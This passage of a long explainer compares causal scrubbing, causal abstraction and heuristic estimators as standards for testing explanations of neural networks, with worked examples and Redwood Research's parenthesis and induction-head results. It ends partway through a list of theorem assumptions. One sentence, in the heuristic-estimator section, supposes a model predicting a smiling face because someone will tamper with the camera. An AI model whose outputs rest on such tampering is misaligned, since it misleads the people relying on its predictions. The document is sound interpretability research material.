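# Causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and heuristic estimators as standards for explaining neural networks

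## What does it mean to test an explanation of a neural network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A typical explanation describes what certain parts of the network do and how they combine to produce the output. Causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and heuristic estimators are proposals for judging whether such an explanation is correct. In causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, researchers test the explanation experimentally by swapping pieces of the network's internal state between inputs and checking whether the output is what they would expect if the explanation were correct. Heuristic estimators come from mathematics, where the explanation is an argument about a number and the question is what estimate of that number a reasonable procedure should return when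 given the argument.

The field has no settled standard for testing an explanation of a neural network. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that researchers mostly relied on ad hoc checks, so that judging a result took a deep understanding of both the network and the explanation. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still found no standard evaluation and warned that current practice rewards explanations for being persuasive rather than faithful.

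### Activations, graphs and behaviours

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical operations. The intermediate numbers are called activations, a term that covers anything from one neuron's value to all the numbers a large module outputs. A computational graph shows each operation as a node, with an arrow to every later operation that uses its result. One network has many such graphs, because a researcher can split a node into several or merge several into one without changing what the network computes.

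Testing an explanation requires a precise statement of what it explains. Redwood Research defines this as the average of a function f over a dataset D, written E[f(x)]. Suppose we want to explain why a model gets low loss on certain inputs, where loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Each item in D is then an input paired with its correct label, and f runs the network on the input and computes the loss against the label. In one of Redwood Research's test cases, a small network classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced with an average loss of 0.0003. An explanation would have to account for why the average loss is this low.

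Other behaviours can be described in the same way. If a language model tends to continue "A B … A" with "B", D can hold prompts of that form and f can measure how well the model predicts the final "B". Loss is the most common choice for f, but not the only one. Averaging loses information, since two networks can have the same average loss but err on different inputs. *Causal scrubbing* defends averaging in its appendix, arguing that explaining the full spread of outputs would also mean explaining noise, including the outputs of a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting.

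A hypothesis is the explanation in testable form. It has a simpler computational graph of the steps the network supposedly carries out, and a mapping from each step to the matching part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, parts of the network with no counterpart in the simpler graph are unimportant for the behaviour.

### Two circuits that add

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network has a "left-first" circuit, which computes x + y at an internal location L1, keeps z at another location L2, and then adds the two. No number of correct answers can confirm this, because a "right-first" circuit, which computes y + z at L1 and keeps x at L2, would give the same output for every input.

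We can test an explanation of the circuit with an intervention. We run the circuit on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at L1. We then run it on (1, 3, 5), but replace L1's normal activation with the recorded one.

| | Left-first circuit | Right-first circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output on (1, 3, 5) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Value at L1 on (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 11 |
| Output on (1, 3, 5) after the swap | 9 + 5 = 14 | 11 + 1 = 12 |

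The hypothesis predicts 14, so the right-first circuit fails, but a single swap can still mislead. Geiger and colleagues use the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), for which both circuits give 12 because each number rises by the same amount. They therefore require the match to hold for every pair of inputs. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, the right-first circuit matches the left-first prediction on 6.7% of all pairs through coincidences of this kind.

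Many explanations can also fit a small trained network. *Exclusive or* returns 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) took one small network trained to compute this function and enumerated every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute it alone. Eighty-five circuits had perfect accuracy. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, not counting those that spread one gate over several neurons.

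Observing activations without changing them is not enough to show which mechanism a network uses. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads a piece of information from a network's activations. But Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role in the output. The difference between mechanisms matters even when outputs agree. In a Stanford AI Lab blog post, researchers who developed causal abstraction write that networks can have perfect accuracy on a task and still respond wrongly to swaps like the one above. They see this as a warning about how such a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

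### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

Most tests of a mechanism use ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation and measuring how much worse the model performs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual variants. If A(x) is the activation of component A on input x, zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over the dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random from the data.

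Redwood Research argues for resampling because it directly tests what people mean when they say that a component doesn't matter. They mean that the network makes no use of which input the component's activations came from, though it may need them to have their usual size and spread. They can't mean that the network ignores the component entirely, since filling it with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. Resampling replaces the activations with ones from another input, which keeps them in their normal range but removes the link to the current input.

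Zero and mean ablation can instead test how the network responds to activations that never occur in training. For example, if a component's activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle, and training never shaped how the rest of the network responds there. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a network that predicts a quantity and happens to predict larger values when one irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on inputs where the network's prediction was already too high, and harmful where it was too low.

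Its other example is a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which switches off random components during training so that the network can work without any one of them. The output normally depends on M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, the network uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose M2's mean is zero, so that zero and mean ablation are the same. The false claim that M2 is irrelevant then passes both tests, because setting M2 to zero recreates the dropout condition and performance barely changes. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output for another input, which doesn't trigger the switch to M3, so performance drops.

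In a simplified version without M1, the right answer is +1 or −1 equally often, and M2 and M3 both hold it. The network outputs M2's value unless that value is 0, in which case it outputs M3's. Zero-ablating M2 then leaves every answer correct, while resampling it makes half of them wrong.

Whether that second result is the right one depends on the question. Li and Janson ask how well a network could do without a component, and the network could do perfectly well without M2. They distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt performance: *deletion*, which removes information the network needed, and *spoofing*, which inserts false information. All the damage from resampling M2 comes from spoofing. They propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that raises the loss least. They compared methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in a task where it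 must complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was only 17.7% of the increase under resampling and 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation. Resampling is therefore a poor measure of whether a network could do without a component. But Redwood Research wants to find out whether the network as it stands uses the information in M2, and for that purpose resampling still gives the right answer and zero ablation the wrong one.

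Resampling avoids the particular errors of zero and mean ablation, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic network state. Each replacement value is natural by itself, yet the combination may be one that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a pair of activations always stays within a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from its centre. Such states are often harmless because later layers respond to them as they would to normal ones. Grant and colleagues call a state pernicious when it activates a pathway that is dormant on natural inputs, and they construct examples where such a pathway produces exactly the output that the hypothesis predicted.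 *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that results depend on the metric and the reference distribution as well as the replacement value, and that researchers often leave all three implicit.

### Three ideas of an explanation

In causal scrubbing, an explanation is a statement about which activations one can exchange without affecting the behaviour. If L1 in the adding network carries only x + y, then its activation on (1, 3, 5) should be interchangeable with its activation on any input whose first two numbers sum to 4. Causal scrubbing makes all the exchanges that an explanation permits at once and checks whether the average behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research built it to check human researchers' interpretations, and hoped that a mechanical test would also let computers search for explanations, including ones too complicated for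 anyone to understand. Redwood credits the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on heuristic arguments, as a strong influence, and took from it the view that an explanation is *defeasible*, meaning that, unlike a proof, it can look good at first and later be overturned by a better argument.

In causal abstraction, an explanation consists of a small algorithm whose variables can be set by hand and an alignment that matches each variable to a part of the network. The explanation is correct when setting a variable in the algorithm and making the matching swap in the network always lead to the same output. Causal scrubbing tests swaps that should change nothing, whereas the swap in the adding network should change the answer to a particular value. Geiger and colleagues took the underlying theory from earlier work on when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed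 one. They first used it to investigate why one network scored 88% on a difficult test of logical inference in language when another scored 46%. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the broader aim is an algorithm that people can consult instead of the network to judge whether the network is robust, fair or safe to deploy.

In ARC's version, an explanation is an argument that supports an estimate and stays open to correction, and testing it involves no swapping. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians guess at things they can't prove. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so if nothing connects the primality of x with that of x + 2, there should be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs of primes two apart below N. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs one apart, but that estimate has to be corrected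 because one of x and x + 1 is always even. A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, subject to conditions such as linearity and respect for proofs. Christiano and colleagues wanted it for failures too rare to find by testing. Telling a failure probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by random sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs. They also wanted to tell apart identical predictions with different causes. For example, a model might predict a smiling face on camera because someone will be smiling, or because someone will tamper with the camera.

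### What a good test has to do

It is easy to run together several things one might want from any of these standards.

One requirement for a test is that true explanations pass it. A test can wrongly reject a true explanation because the intervention itself disrupts the network. For example, mean ablation can make an irrelevant module look useful.

We might also want a test to reject false explanations. In the dropout example, a false explanation passed the zero-ablation test. Redwood Research says that causal scrubbing doesn't guarantee rejection either and that, for instance, it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset.

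The last is that a test should give some credit to more specific explanations. A hypothesis that treats the whole adding network as a single step from (x, y, z) to the sum is true, permits no exchange that could contradict it, and passes perfectly, but it leaves open whether the circuit is left-first or right-first. A lookup table of the network's outputs has the same problem. Redwood Research prefers the more specific of two hypotheses, other things being equal, but it does not define "specific" or include this preference in the test.

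The same demands apply to the arguments given to a heuristic estimator. A sound argument should move the estimate to the correct value, and a spurious one should not. Another question, as before, is whether an argument that reveals the mechanism gets more credit than one that only gives the correct number.

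## How does causal scrubbing test a hypothesis?

A computer can only test a hypothesis about a network if the hypothesis comes in a fixed format. Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the network. It has to return the same value as f, the function whose average we want to explain, on every input in the dataset.
- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes usually compute features that a person can describe.
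- c is the correspondence. It matches each node of I to its own node of G, and wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have an arrow between their counterparts.

In mathematical terms, c is an injective graph homomorphism, where "injective" means that no two nodes of I share a node of G.

In Redwood's running example, each input has three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and a True or False label y. Components A, B and C of the network each read all three numbers, and component D combines their activations into an answer. The behaviour is the average loss of D's answer measured against y. In the interpretation, node A′ checks whether z1 is greater than 3, B′ checks whether z2 is greater than 3, and D′ is true if either check succeeds. Neither component C nor z3 has a counterpart in the interpretation, so both are unimportant under the hypothesis.

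The correspondence gives no rule for translating "true" at A′ into a particular activation at A, so the algorithm tests whether inputs that give the same value at A′ have interchangeable activations at A. Redwood concedes that interchangeability is a weaker claim than that A represents "z1 is greater than 3", but considers it enough for a meaningful test. The interpretation can also be a flawed rule of thumb. If D′ disagrees with the label on some inputs, the hypothesis predicts that the network gets those inputs wrong.

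### Rewriting the network

G only has to give the same output as the network on every input, so researchers can replace the network's graph with any other graph that does this. Two functions that agree on every input have the same average, and explaining one average also explains the other. If researchers had to use the original graph, a hypothesis could refer only to the components that the network's designers happened to define.

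Suppose a feature occupies one direction in the space of a component's activations. We can write the activation as its projection onto that direction plus a remainder, give each part its own node, and match only the projection to the feature. Scrubbing then resamples the remainder. Similarly, if a formula φ predicts a component's activation from the input x, we can write the activation as φ(x) plus an error and treat the error as unimportant, so that scrubbing resamples it. If φ is a poor formula, the error contains information that the network uses, and resampling it makes the network perform worse.

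The same approach works for a neuron that responds to two unrelated features. We expand its output into one term for each feature and one for the interference between them, then resample the interference. The interference is as large as before on average, but it occurs on different inputs. Redwood Research accepts that such an explanation has to be as large as the network would be if all its neurons were split up.

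Two researchers using causal scrubbing can rewrite the same network into graphs of different shapes. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft on the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls this freedom one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. Redwood had no general way to merge the two researchers' hypotheses into one.

### One run of the algorithm

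The algorithm works back from the output towards the inputs. At each node, it draws a new input at random from those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. In the run below on Redwood's example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are Redwood's, and the others are illustrative.

1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7, True). The loss will use its label.
2. D′ is true on this input. Draw another input on which D′ is true, (8, 0, 4, True), and use it as the reference for D.
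3. On (8, 0, 4), A′ is true and B′ is false. Draw an input for A on which A′ is true, (4, 1, 9), and an input for B on which B′ is false, (6, 2, 5). C is unimportant, so draw any input for it, say (1, 3, 8).
4. According to the hypothesis, A depends only on z1. Keep z1 = 4 and take z2 and z3 from a random input, so that A runs on (4, 0, 2). In the same way, keep z2 = 2 for B and take the other numbers from another random input, so that B runs on (3, 2, 6).
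5. Feed the resulting activations of A, B and C into D, and compute the loss against the label True.

If the hypothesis is right, A's activation represents "true", B's represents "false", and D still gives the right answer, even though B′ was true on the original input. The scrubbed expectation is the average loss over many such runs.

Now suppose that A checks z2 and B checks z1 instead. This network also answers every input correctly. But in the run above, A receives z2 = 0 and B receives z1 = 3, so D answers False when the label is True. If the three numbers are independent random digits from 0 to 9, the scrubbed network is right in 73% of runs. Shuffling its answers among the inputs would give the same figure.

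Scrubbing also distinguishes the two circuits that add x, y and z. To test the left-first hypothesis on (1, 3, 5), we can take L1's value from (2, 2, 9), where x + y is also 4, and L2's value from (7, 0, 5), where z is also 5. The left-first circuit still outputs 9, while the right-first circuit outputs 11 + 7 = 18.

A commenter on Redwood Research's post asked whether causal scrubbing could also include swaps that should change the behaviour, as causal abstraction does. The reply was that such swaps might put the network into unfamiliar states, where even a correct explanation would fail the test.

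### Shared inputs and separate copies

In step 4, z2 and z3 came from the same random input because causal scrubbing uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed directly into a given node. If each of these nodes had its own random input, the result would depend on how finely the researcher drew the graph. For example, a researcher who drew a whole layer as one node would take its activations from a single input, while one who drew its eight components separately would mix activations from eight inputs and might get a different loss.

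Unimportant parents of different nodes get separate draws, as A and B did. Redwood Research considers other sampling rules reasonable too, but thinks they test slightly different hypotheses, since more independent draws make the claim more specific. It doesn't draw every unimportant node separately because the network probably needs some of the usual correlations between its activations, though nobody knows in advance which ones.

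Drawing separate inputs for A, B and C is easiest to picture on a treeified graph, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Replacing A's activation is then the same as replacing the copies of the input that lead into A. Treeification matters most when one component feeds several others. The component appears once for each path and can have a different activation in each place, whereas in an ordinary graph it has one activation per run, which all the later components receive. The algorithm follows one path at a time without building the tree, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

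Some hypotheses are hard to test because a swap requires exact agreement. If a component encodes a continuous quantity such as a proportion, two inputs with nearly the same value cannot be swapped. Redwood considers it inconsistent to require perfect agreement for each swap while accepting hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly. It tried a generalised version that gives different swaps different probabilities, but did not settle how to combine hypotheses in that version. The dataset must also contain suitable replacements. There is probably only one text on the web with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234, so a hypothesis about that pattern permits no swap.

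### Which correlations survive

Scrubbing breaks many of the correlations between activations, and Redwood Research proves in an appendix exactly which ones remain. By Lemma 1, the values that arrive together at a node of the treeified interpretation graph have the same joint distribution under scrubbing as when the whole graph runs on a single input from the dataset. In the running example, A′ and B′ both feed D′. If z1 exceeds 3 in the data exactly when z2 does, then scrubbing never gives D an A activation that represents "true" alongside a B activation that represents "false".

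The draws begin with the reference input, an ordinary sample from the dataset, and work backward from the output. Each later draw replaces an input with a random one that has the same value at some node. If you sort a deck of cards into piles, draw a card from the whole deck, and replace it with a random card from the same pile, you are still equally likely to end up with any card. Likewise, the input drawn for any node is, taken alone, an ordinary sample. The inputs drawn for that node's parents match its input on the features those parents supply, so the features that reach the node together also occur together in a real input.

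If the treeified graph has n copies of the input, scrubbing defines a probability distribution over lists of n inputs. By Theorem 2, this distribution has the highest entropy of all those that satisfy Lemma 1. Entropy is the standard measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is, so scrubbing keeps the relations that the interpretation specifies and adds no others. We can therefore also read the scrubbed expectation as an estimate of the behaviour made by someone who knows only those relations.

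The proof works back through the tree one node at a time. Let V be a node's output, W its inputs, and Z the values on the other branches at that stage. Then

H(W, Z) = H(V, Z) + H(W | V) − MI(W; Z | V).

H is entropy, H(W | V) is the entropy left in W once V is known, and MI(W; Z | V) is the mutual information, or how much W and Z still depend on each other once V is known. The previous step has already made H(V, Z) as large as possible, and Lemma 1 fixes H(W | V). Mutual information can't be negative, so the best value for the last term is zero. Scrubbing achieves this because it uses only V to choose W. For example, once A′ is true, the choice of z1 from the numbers above 3 doesn't depend on the draws for B and C. Repeating the step back to the inputs gives the theorem.

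The scrubbed inputs therefore have more entropy when the interpretation's nodes discard more information. Redwood tentatively suggested using this to reward specific explanations, by limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy, but had not worked out the idea.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood reports its results as the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network)

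L_network is the loss of the original network, L_scrubbed is the scrubbed expectation of the loss, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the network's outputs. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means scrubbing raised it as much as shuffling the labels did. Scores can fall outside this range. Redwood calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an aid for comparing losses.

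The parenthesis classifier, the first network tested, is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has three layers, each with two attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence. Redwood numbers heads by layer and then by position in the layer, starting from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

Earlier work on this network had suggested an algorithm, which Redwood Research turned into three claims. Claim 1 is that only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, while head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. Claim 2 is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information only from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has stored the overall proportion of open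 parentheses. Claim 3 is that head 2.1 combines separate checks of the nesting depth at each position.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

More specific claims permit more swaps, so errors in the hypothesis reduce the model's performance more. When the hypothesis includes all three claims, a single run combines up to 51 different strings, 42 of which each supply head 2.1's input at one position. Because head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position, one misleading activation can change the answer to "unbalanced".

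Redwood reached some of these scores only after making corrections. It first tested claim 1 without the check for an opening parenthesis and recovered 88%, which rose to 93% when it added the check. The omission was hard to detect from the 88% alone, because the two versions of the test agree on most strings. Claim 3 initially gave 77%, on the assumption that head 0.0 attends only to the current parenthesis and later ones. The score rose to 84% after Redwood accounted for the head also paying some attention to earlier ones.

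These scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignores its input and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of about 0.57. The full hypothesis has a higher loss, 1.22. If we set 0% at the constant guess instead of at shuffled labels, its score changes from 72% to about −113%. The scrubbed network is still right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but it is so confident that its mistakes add a lot to the loss. Redwood chose shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. With that baseline, a hypothesis that the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs would score exactly 0%.

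### Induction heads

In the second experiment, Redwood studied a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each, some of which were induction heads. If a token (a word or piece of a word) has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head finds what followed it and makes the model more likely to predict that next. For example, after reading "Dursley" once, the model can complete a later "Durs" with "ley".

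An attention head matches a *query* from the current position against a *key* from each earlier position, and copies a *value* from the positions that match best. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values come directly from the tokens, while the keys come from a "previous-token head" in the first layer, which marks each position with the token before it.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on web text, at tokens after which induction is likely to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers ran the induction heads on a different text. The percentages in this experiment are shares of that 0.053 gap, so they are not comparable with the parenthesis scores, where 0% corresponds to shuffled labels.

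| Version | What the hypothesis lets the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Queries and values: the token itself. Keys: the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | Also the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2 | For queries and keys, the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
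| 3 | For queries and keys, the full output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | As version 2, but with a simplified form of three of those heads for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The parts of the standard account score between 51% and 90% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together.

Version 1 accounted for first-layer heads often attending to the current token, which changes its representation predictably. The induction heads had learned to work with this changed representation. Version 2 let the induction heads match several tokens in a row, which is stronger evidence of a repeated phrase than one matching token.

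Version 3 dealt with three heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention depends on where the copies are, so an average over many texts describes it badly. The researchers stopped scrubbing these heads and the previous-token head in the queries and keys. The score rose to 91%, but only because the hypothesis no longer made any claim about how these four heads worked. In version 4 they added a claim about the first three heads, that attending to another copy of a token has much the same effect as attending to the token itself. They modelled these heads as always attending to the current token and resampled the error. The score fell by five percentage points, but they preferred the more specific hypothesis.

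Even version 4 is less specific than the parenthesis hypothesis. Its interpretation graph is a copy of the network's graph with the supposedly unimportant arrows removed, and its nodes pass on their full values instead of computing a named feature. The 86% is therefore evidence about which paths through the network matter, but not about what information those paths carry.

### What the percentages mean

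A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he could interpret these numbers. He now wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The actual scores suggested that the explanations were partly correct, but he couldn't tell whether they were good enough for AI safety work or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

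In a later review, Shlegeris still called loss recovered the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. The two positions are compatible. The experiments show that loss recovered can rank hypotheses about the same behaviour against a fixed baseline, and each improvement to the induction-head hypothesis came from finding something the previous version had missed. But the method doesn't specify what score is high enough.

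The review describes the project's main contribution as negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. He said few others had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers put little effort into checking whether explanations are faithful.

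Some commenters on the review disputed part of this. One had written a version of the test for small networks that do modular arithmetic and found that the published explanation held up quite well. The same commenter pointed to researchers who had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. Another commenter defended the algorithm's complexity, arguing that a single score for a whole explanation requires making every intervention at once. Earlier, a reader had worried that causal scrubbing was too strict about what counts as a circuit.

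In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026), Shlegeris recalled that the scores for well-known explanations were "pretty unimpressive" and had made the team doubt that it understood these models. Ryan Greenblatt, who also helped develop the method, had separately studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was", and found many small heuristics with no simple summary. He argued that researchers often show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour without asking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Causal scrubbing requires researchers to address that question, though the answer depends on the baseline. Both thought in hindsight that Redwood should not have worked on interpretability.

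### Use in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to validate a circuit causally. Recent experiments have adopted the principle of causal scrubbing more readily than the full procedure. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with raising the standard of proof by requiring behaviour to stay the same under swaps that leave the hypothesised variable unchanged. It applies this idea to transformers trained on data from a random process that the researchers specified, so they know the correct high-level description in advance.

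*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) comes closer to attempting causal scrubbing itself. It studies networks with most of their connections set to zero, which makes their circuits unusually easy to isolate. The paper draws heavily on causal scrubbing but acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. In early experiments, even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test with mean ablation, so the researchers used mean ablation and argued that the loss of rigour was tolerable.

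The paper also explains why swapping activations only within matched pairs of prompts would have been too lenient. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so such swaps can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name to the output. Causal scrubbing draws replacements from the whole dataset, where the names differ, so it would expose a hypothesis that left that part out. The paper leaves circuits that pass full causal scrubbing to future work.

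## How does causal abstraction test one, and how much depends on the alignment map?

Causal abstraction also tests swaps that should change the output, so its definition includes a rule, absent from causal scrubbing, for translating the network's activations into values of the high-level model. This rule is the alignment map, and the result of the test depends heavily on which maps researchers allow.

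### Exact abstraction

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the high-level model as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule.

A network that adds x, y and z might store x + y at location L1 as 2(x + y) + 1 and store z unchanged at L2. Later layers would decode L1 and add the result to z. The high-level model has a variable S for x + y, a variable W for z, and the output S + W. The alignment map computes S from L1 by subtracting 1 and halving. It copies L2 to W and the network's output to the high-level model's output.

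Now run the network on (1, 3, 5), but set L1 to 19. We can reach a state of the high-level model in two ways:

1. Intervene on the network, then translate. The network outputs 9 + 5 = 14, and its state translates into S = 9, W = 5 and output 14.
2. Translate the intervention, then run the high-level model. Setting L1 to 19 translates into setting S to 9. On (1, 3, 5) with S = 9, the high-level model has W = 5 and output 14.

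The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network if the two routes always end in the same state. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the high-level model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is its translation, and τ is the alignment map. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation. Setting L1 to 20 has no translation, because 20 does not encode any whole number.

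*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement of this kind does not show where in the network each high-level variable is. A stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, requires dividing the neurons into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for neurons the map ignores. The map must compute each variable from its own group alone.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small hand-built network for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Two of the neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Both are 0 when the first two objects are the same, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The high-level variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to these two neurons together,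 and the map computes its value by checking whether their activations are equal.

### Interchange interventions

Nobody knows in advance what code a trained network uses, so an interchange intervention takes the new value from another input. In the adding network, the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 19 at L1. If we replace L1's usual 9 with that 19 on the base input (1, 3, 5), the network outputs 14. The high-level model also gives 14 when we take S = 9 from the same source. We don't need to know that 19 stands for 9, because both values come from the same source input.

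Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (swaps tried).

On digits from 0 to 9, the network above has an IIA of 100%, while the right-first circuit has only 6.7%. What counts as a low score depends on the task, since guessing gives 50% when the answer is "yes" or "no" equally often.

Comparing outputs is a weaker check than exact abstraction, which constrains the whole state. Suppose the high-level model still computes S = x + y and W = z but outputs only whether the total is odd or even. Suppose also that the network's L1 holds only whether x + y is odd or even. Every swap gives matching outputs, so IIA is 100%. But L1 has the same activation when x + y is 4 as when it is 6, so no map can recover S from it, and the high-level model is not an exact abstraction. To detect this, researchers would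 also have to compare the intermediate variables, which requires the written-out map that interchange interventions let them avoid.

### Distributed alignment search

The first experiments with causal abstraction matched each high-level variable to a set of neurons. Trained networks usually spread a feature over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several features. Suppose our adding network stores s = x + y and z in two neurons, a and b, as

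a = 0.6s − 0.8z and b = 0.8s + 0.6z,

and later layers compute the total as −0.2a + 1.4b. Neither neuron holds x + y, so swapping one neuron at a time fails.

| Run | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, (1, 3, 5) | −1.6 | 6.2 | 9 |
| Source, (4, 5, 6) | 0.6 | 10.8 | 15 |
| Base with a from the source | 0.6 | 6.2 | 8.56 |
| Base with b from the source | −1.6 | 10.8 | 15.44 |
| Base with s from the source | 1.4 | 10.2 | 14 |

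For the last row, we rotate the axes so that one of them measures s and the other measures z. The base state becomes (4, 5) and the source state (9, 6). We replace the 4 with the 9 to get (9, 5), then rotate back to get a = 1.4 and b = 10.2. Grant and colleagues give the general formula:

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source].

R is the change of axes, I is the identity, and D keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable we want to swap. The alignment map now applies an invertible change of coordinates, then computes each variable from its own block of the new coordinates.

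*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher first decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets, then makes many swaps between random pairs of inputs. The high-level model determines the correct answer for each swap, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network more likely to give that answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The final score is IIA on new swaps. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

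"Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations", which introduced DAS, tests it on a network trained on hierarchical equality. The paper found no grouping of neurons that matched the two-step algorithm (check each pair, then compare the results), but rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal it.

The older theory of causal abstraction did not cover variables that share neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) extends it with a broader kind of intervention, which can change the rule that sets a variable's value without replacing that rule with a fixed value. Some families of these interventions behave just like setting ordinary variables, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. Swapping values in rotated coordinates is an intervention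 of this kind.

They claim that the extended theory is a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability. It exactly defines a feature spread over many neurons, a neuron with several meanings, and an approximately faithful explanation, with IIA measuring the approximation. It also describes many existing methods in the same terms, including ablation, causal scrubbing, and steering a model by adding to its activations. They argue that claims about neural networks can meet the highest standard of falsification because researchers can measure and change every activation precisely. But the general definition permits any invertible change of coordinates, however complicated.

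### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom the test has almost no content. Their Theorem 1 has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
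- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
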